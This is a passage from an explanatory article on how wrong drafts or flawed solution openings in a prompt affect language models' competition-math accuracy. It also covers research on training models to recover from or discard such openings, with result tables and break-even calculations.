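Repeated attempts are much less useful if the wrong draft stays in the prompt. On AIME 2024, GPT-OSS-20B's chance of solving a problem at least once in five attempts fell from 83.1% without a draft to 40.0% with a wrong one. For Nemotron-32B on HMMT 2025, it fell from 96.4% to 86.3%.

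A middle option between keeping a failed attempt and deleting it is to keep only its beginning. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) tested this on incorrect solutions to AIME 2026 problems that Qwen3-4B had written with thinking on. The researchers cut each solution at ten evenly spaced points and had the model continue 16 times from each cut. In the solutions they show, the model often recovered from the early cuts, but its success rate dropped sharply at some point and stayed low. Cutting before the drop would keep whatever was useful in the opening. But finding the drop this way takes 160 continuations per solution and requires knowing the right answer, so the method is more suited to studying recovery or preparing training material than to helping a user with a new problem.

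### Training a model to start over

The remedies described so far do not change the model itself. Cheng and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-20B to ignore a draft after finding an error in it, which they call fallback behaviour. They chose this model because wrong drafts hurt its performance most, even when it recognised them as wrong.

They collected 40,000 problem-and-draft pairs with correct drafts and 40,000 with wrong ones. For each wrong draft, they joined a check in which GPT-OSS-20B correctly rejected the draft to a correct solution that GPT-OSS-20B had written without any draft. The combined text shows a model rejecting a draft and then solving the problem as if it had never seen the draft. For each correct draft, they joined a check that accepted it to a short passage reusing its answer. They then trained the model to predict these texts.

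The table shows accuracy before and after training. In the clean-slate column, the model is the untrained one.

| Competition | No draft | Wrong draft, before | Wrong draft, after | Right draft, before | Right draft, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 51.9% | 17.5% | 40.6% | 73.1% | 50.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% | 73.6% | 49.0% |
| HMMT 2024 | 40.2% | 13.3% | 19.2% | 70.3% | 44.9% |
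| HMMT 2025 | 58.6% | 21.2% | 27.8% | 76.8% | 49.1% |

The gain on AIME 2024 is large but is based on ten problems. On the other three competitions, training recovered only 2 to 7 of the 27 to 37 points lost. Accuracy after a correct draft fell by 22 to 28 points on all four competitions.

That second result is surprising, because half of the training examples taught the model to reuse correct drafts. After training, its accuracy with a correct draft was close to its clean-slate accuracy in three of the four competitions, and within 10 points in the fourth. This would fit with the model having learned to reject most correct drafts and start over. Cheng and colleagues also think training made the model too cautious, or that the model spent too much of its output on checking.

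Reinforcement learning helped less. The researchers trained the model on the same problems and rewarded only correct final answers, which does not directly teach it how to abandon a draft. Its accuracy after a wrong draft rose by 2 to 5 points.

### Training on flawed openings

Other researchers have built errors into reinforcement learning. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) started Qwen3-4B's solutions with one wrong step and rewarded the model only if it still reached the right answer. GPT-4o-mini wrote the wrong steps, which included calculation errors, such as a flipped sign or a dropped term, and reasoning errors, such as a misapplied rule. One wrong step gives each interior angle of a regular polygon with n sides as 180n / (n − 2) degrees. The correct formula is 180(n − 2) / n. For a seven-sided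 polygon, the correct formula gives about 129 degrees, and the wrong one gives 252, which is impossible.

The researchers compared three mixtures of errors with the untrained model and with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems.

| Training | Ordinary problems | Problems with a flawed opening |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 20% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 41% | 19% |
| Calculation errors | 37% | 21% |
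| Reasoning errors | 38% | 23% |
| Both kinds | 41% | 24% |

Training on both kinds of error gave the best results and didn't reduce accuracy on ordinary problems. But each figure comes from 100 problems, so the difference between 24% and 19% is five correct answers and could easily be chance, as could the ranking of reasoning errors above calculation errors. Amjith and colleagues acknowledge that the error bars overlap. They also limited solutions to 1,024 tokens in training, which leaves a model little room to correct a mistake by starting over.

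*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment, which used a model's own mistakes to get more training out of problems it almost always solves. Reinforcement learning compares good attempts with bad ones, so it teaches the model nothing when every attempt succeeds. A model that succeeds 95% of the time averages less than one failure in 16 attempts. If starting from the opening of a failed solution lowers its success rate to 50%, it averages eight.

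Researchers had a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 1.5 billion weights solve 7,500 problems 128 times each, and found 2,147 problems that it got wrong between one and seven times. For each of these, they took one wrong solution and made nine openings from it, ranging from the first 10% to the first 90%. They kept the opening from which the model recovered closest to half the time, and trained the model to continue from there.

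Training on 2,147 easy problems with wrong openings raised average accuracy on five sets of competition and other mathematics problems from 40.6% to 44.5%, although the test problems had no flawed openings. Ordinary training on the same 2,147 problems gave 40.7%. Training on as many new problems of medium difficulty gave 44.0%, so wrong openings made easy problems about as useful as harder ones. Using the first half of every failed solution as the opening gave 44.3%, so the choice of opening did not matter much.

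The trained model also recovered better from misleading openings, but correct openings helped it less than they helped the comparison models. Kim and colleagues describe this as a mild trade-off. After the gains from the first round of training levelled off, a second round with new mistakes from the improved model brought further gains.

Other methods from 2026 differ mainly in what they reward or imitate. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) has a model imitate successful continuations of its own wrong openings. The training objective is

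loss = − sum over the tokens of the continuation of log p(token | problem, wrong opening, earlier tokens of the continuation)

The sum leaves out the tokens of the wrong opening. If a solution starts with 20 / 5 = 5 and then corrects the result to 4, the model learns to write the correction but not the mistake. Ordinary imitation would make the model more likely to write both.

*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) divides a solution into ordinary steps, steps that report an error and steps that repair one. The model first learns to prefer correct steps, then to detect and fix wrong ones. The theory is that a model must be able to write a good step before it can replace a bad one. GPT-3.5 tried and failed to correct base-9 sums, which is consistent with that theory.

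### Resisting bad context and using good context

Fallback training made wrong drafts less harmful and right drafts less useful. Whether it is worthwhile depends on the share of drafts that are right, and the break-even share can be calculated from the weighted average used for repeated revision. With the figures for AIME 2024, the trained GPT-OSS-20B beats the untrained one only if fewer than about 51% of the drafts are right. The limit is about 19% for both HMMT competitions and 7% for AIME 2025. In most settings where people would choose to keep drafts, the share that are right is probably above these limits.

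For this model, deleting every draft would usually have worked better than training the model to handle them. Without a draft, the untrained model scored 51.9% on AIME 2024, slightly more than the trained model scored with a correct draft. The same was true on AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025.

On AIME 2024, drafts help the untrained model only if more than 62% of them are right, and its own first attempts were right less often than that.

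The trade-off can be smaller. Kim and colleagues' model became better at ordinary problems and lost a little of the benefit of correct openings. Amjith and colleagues found no loss on ordinary problems, but those problems had no opening, so their test can't show whether the model became worse at using a correct one. Tests of a remedy for flawed examples should also include sound examples, because a model that ignores all examples would pass a test with only flawed ones.

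A system could also use one call to judge each draft and have the software delete any draft judged "incorrect" before the next call. This resembles fallback training, except that a deleted draft can't influence the new attempt.

The value of filtering drafts would depend on how accurate the judge is. Suppose, with invented figures, that the judge accepts 90% of right drafts and 20% of wrong ones. Using the untrained model's accuracies on AIME 2024, with its own first attempts as drafts, overall accuracy would be about 58%, compared with 52% for deleting every draft. If the judge accepted 60% of wrong drafts instead, the advantage would disappear. This calculation treats all problems as equally hard, but a judge would probably accept wrong drafts most often on hard problems. In programming, tests may be a good enough judge because they can reject most faulty code. On competition problems,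 the judge is usually another call to a model that may not be able to solve the problem either.
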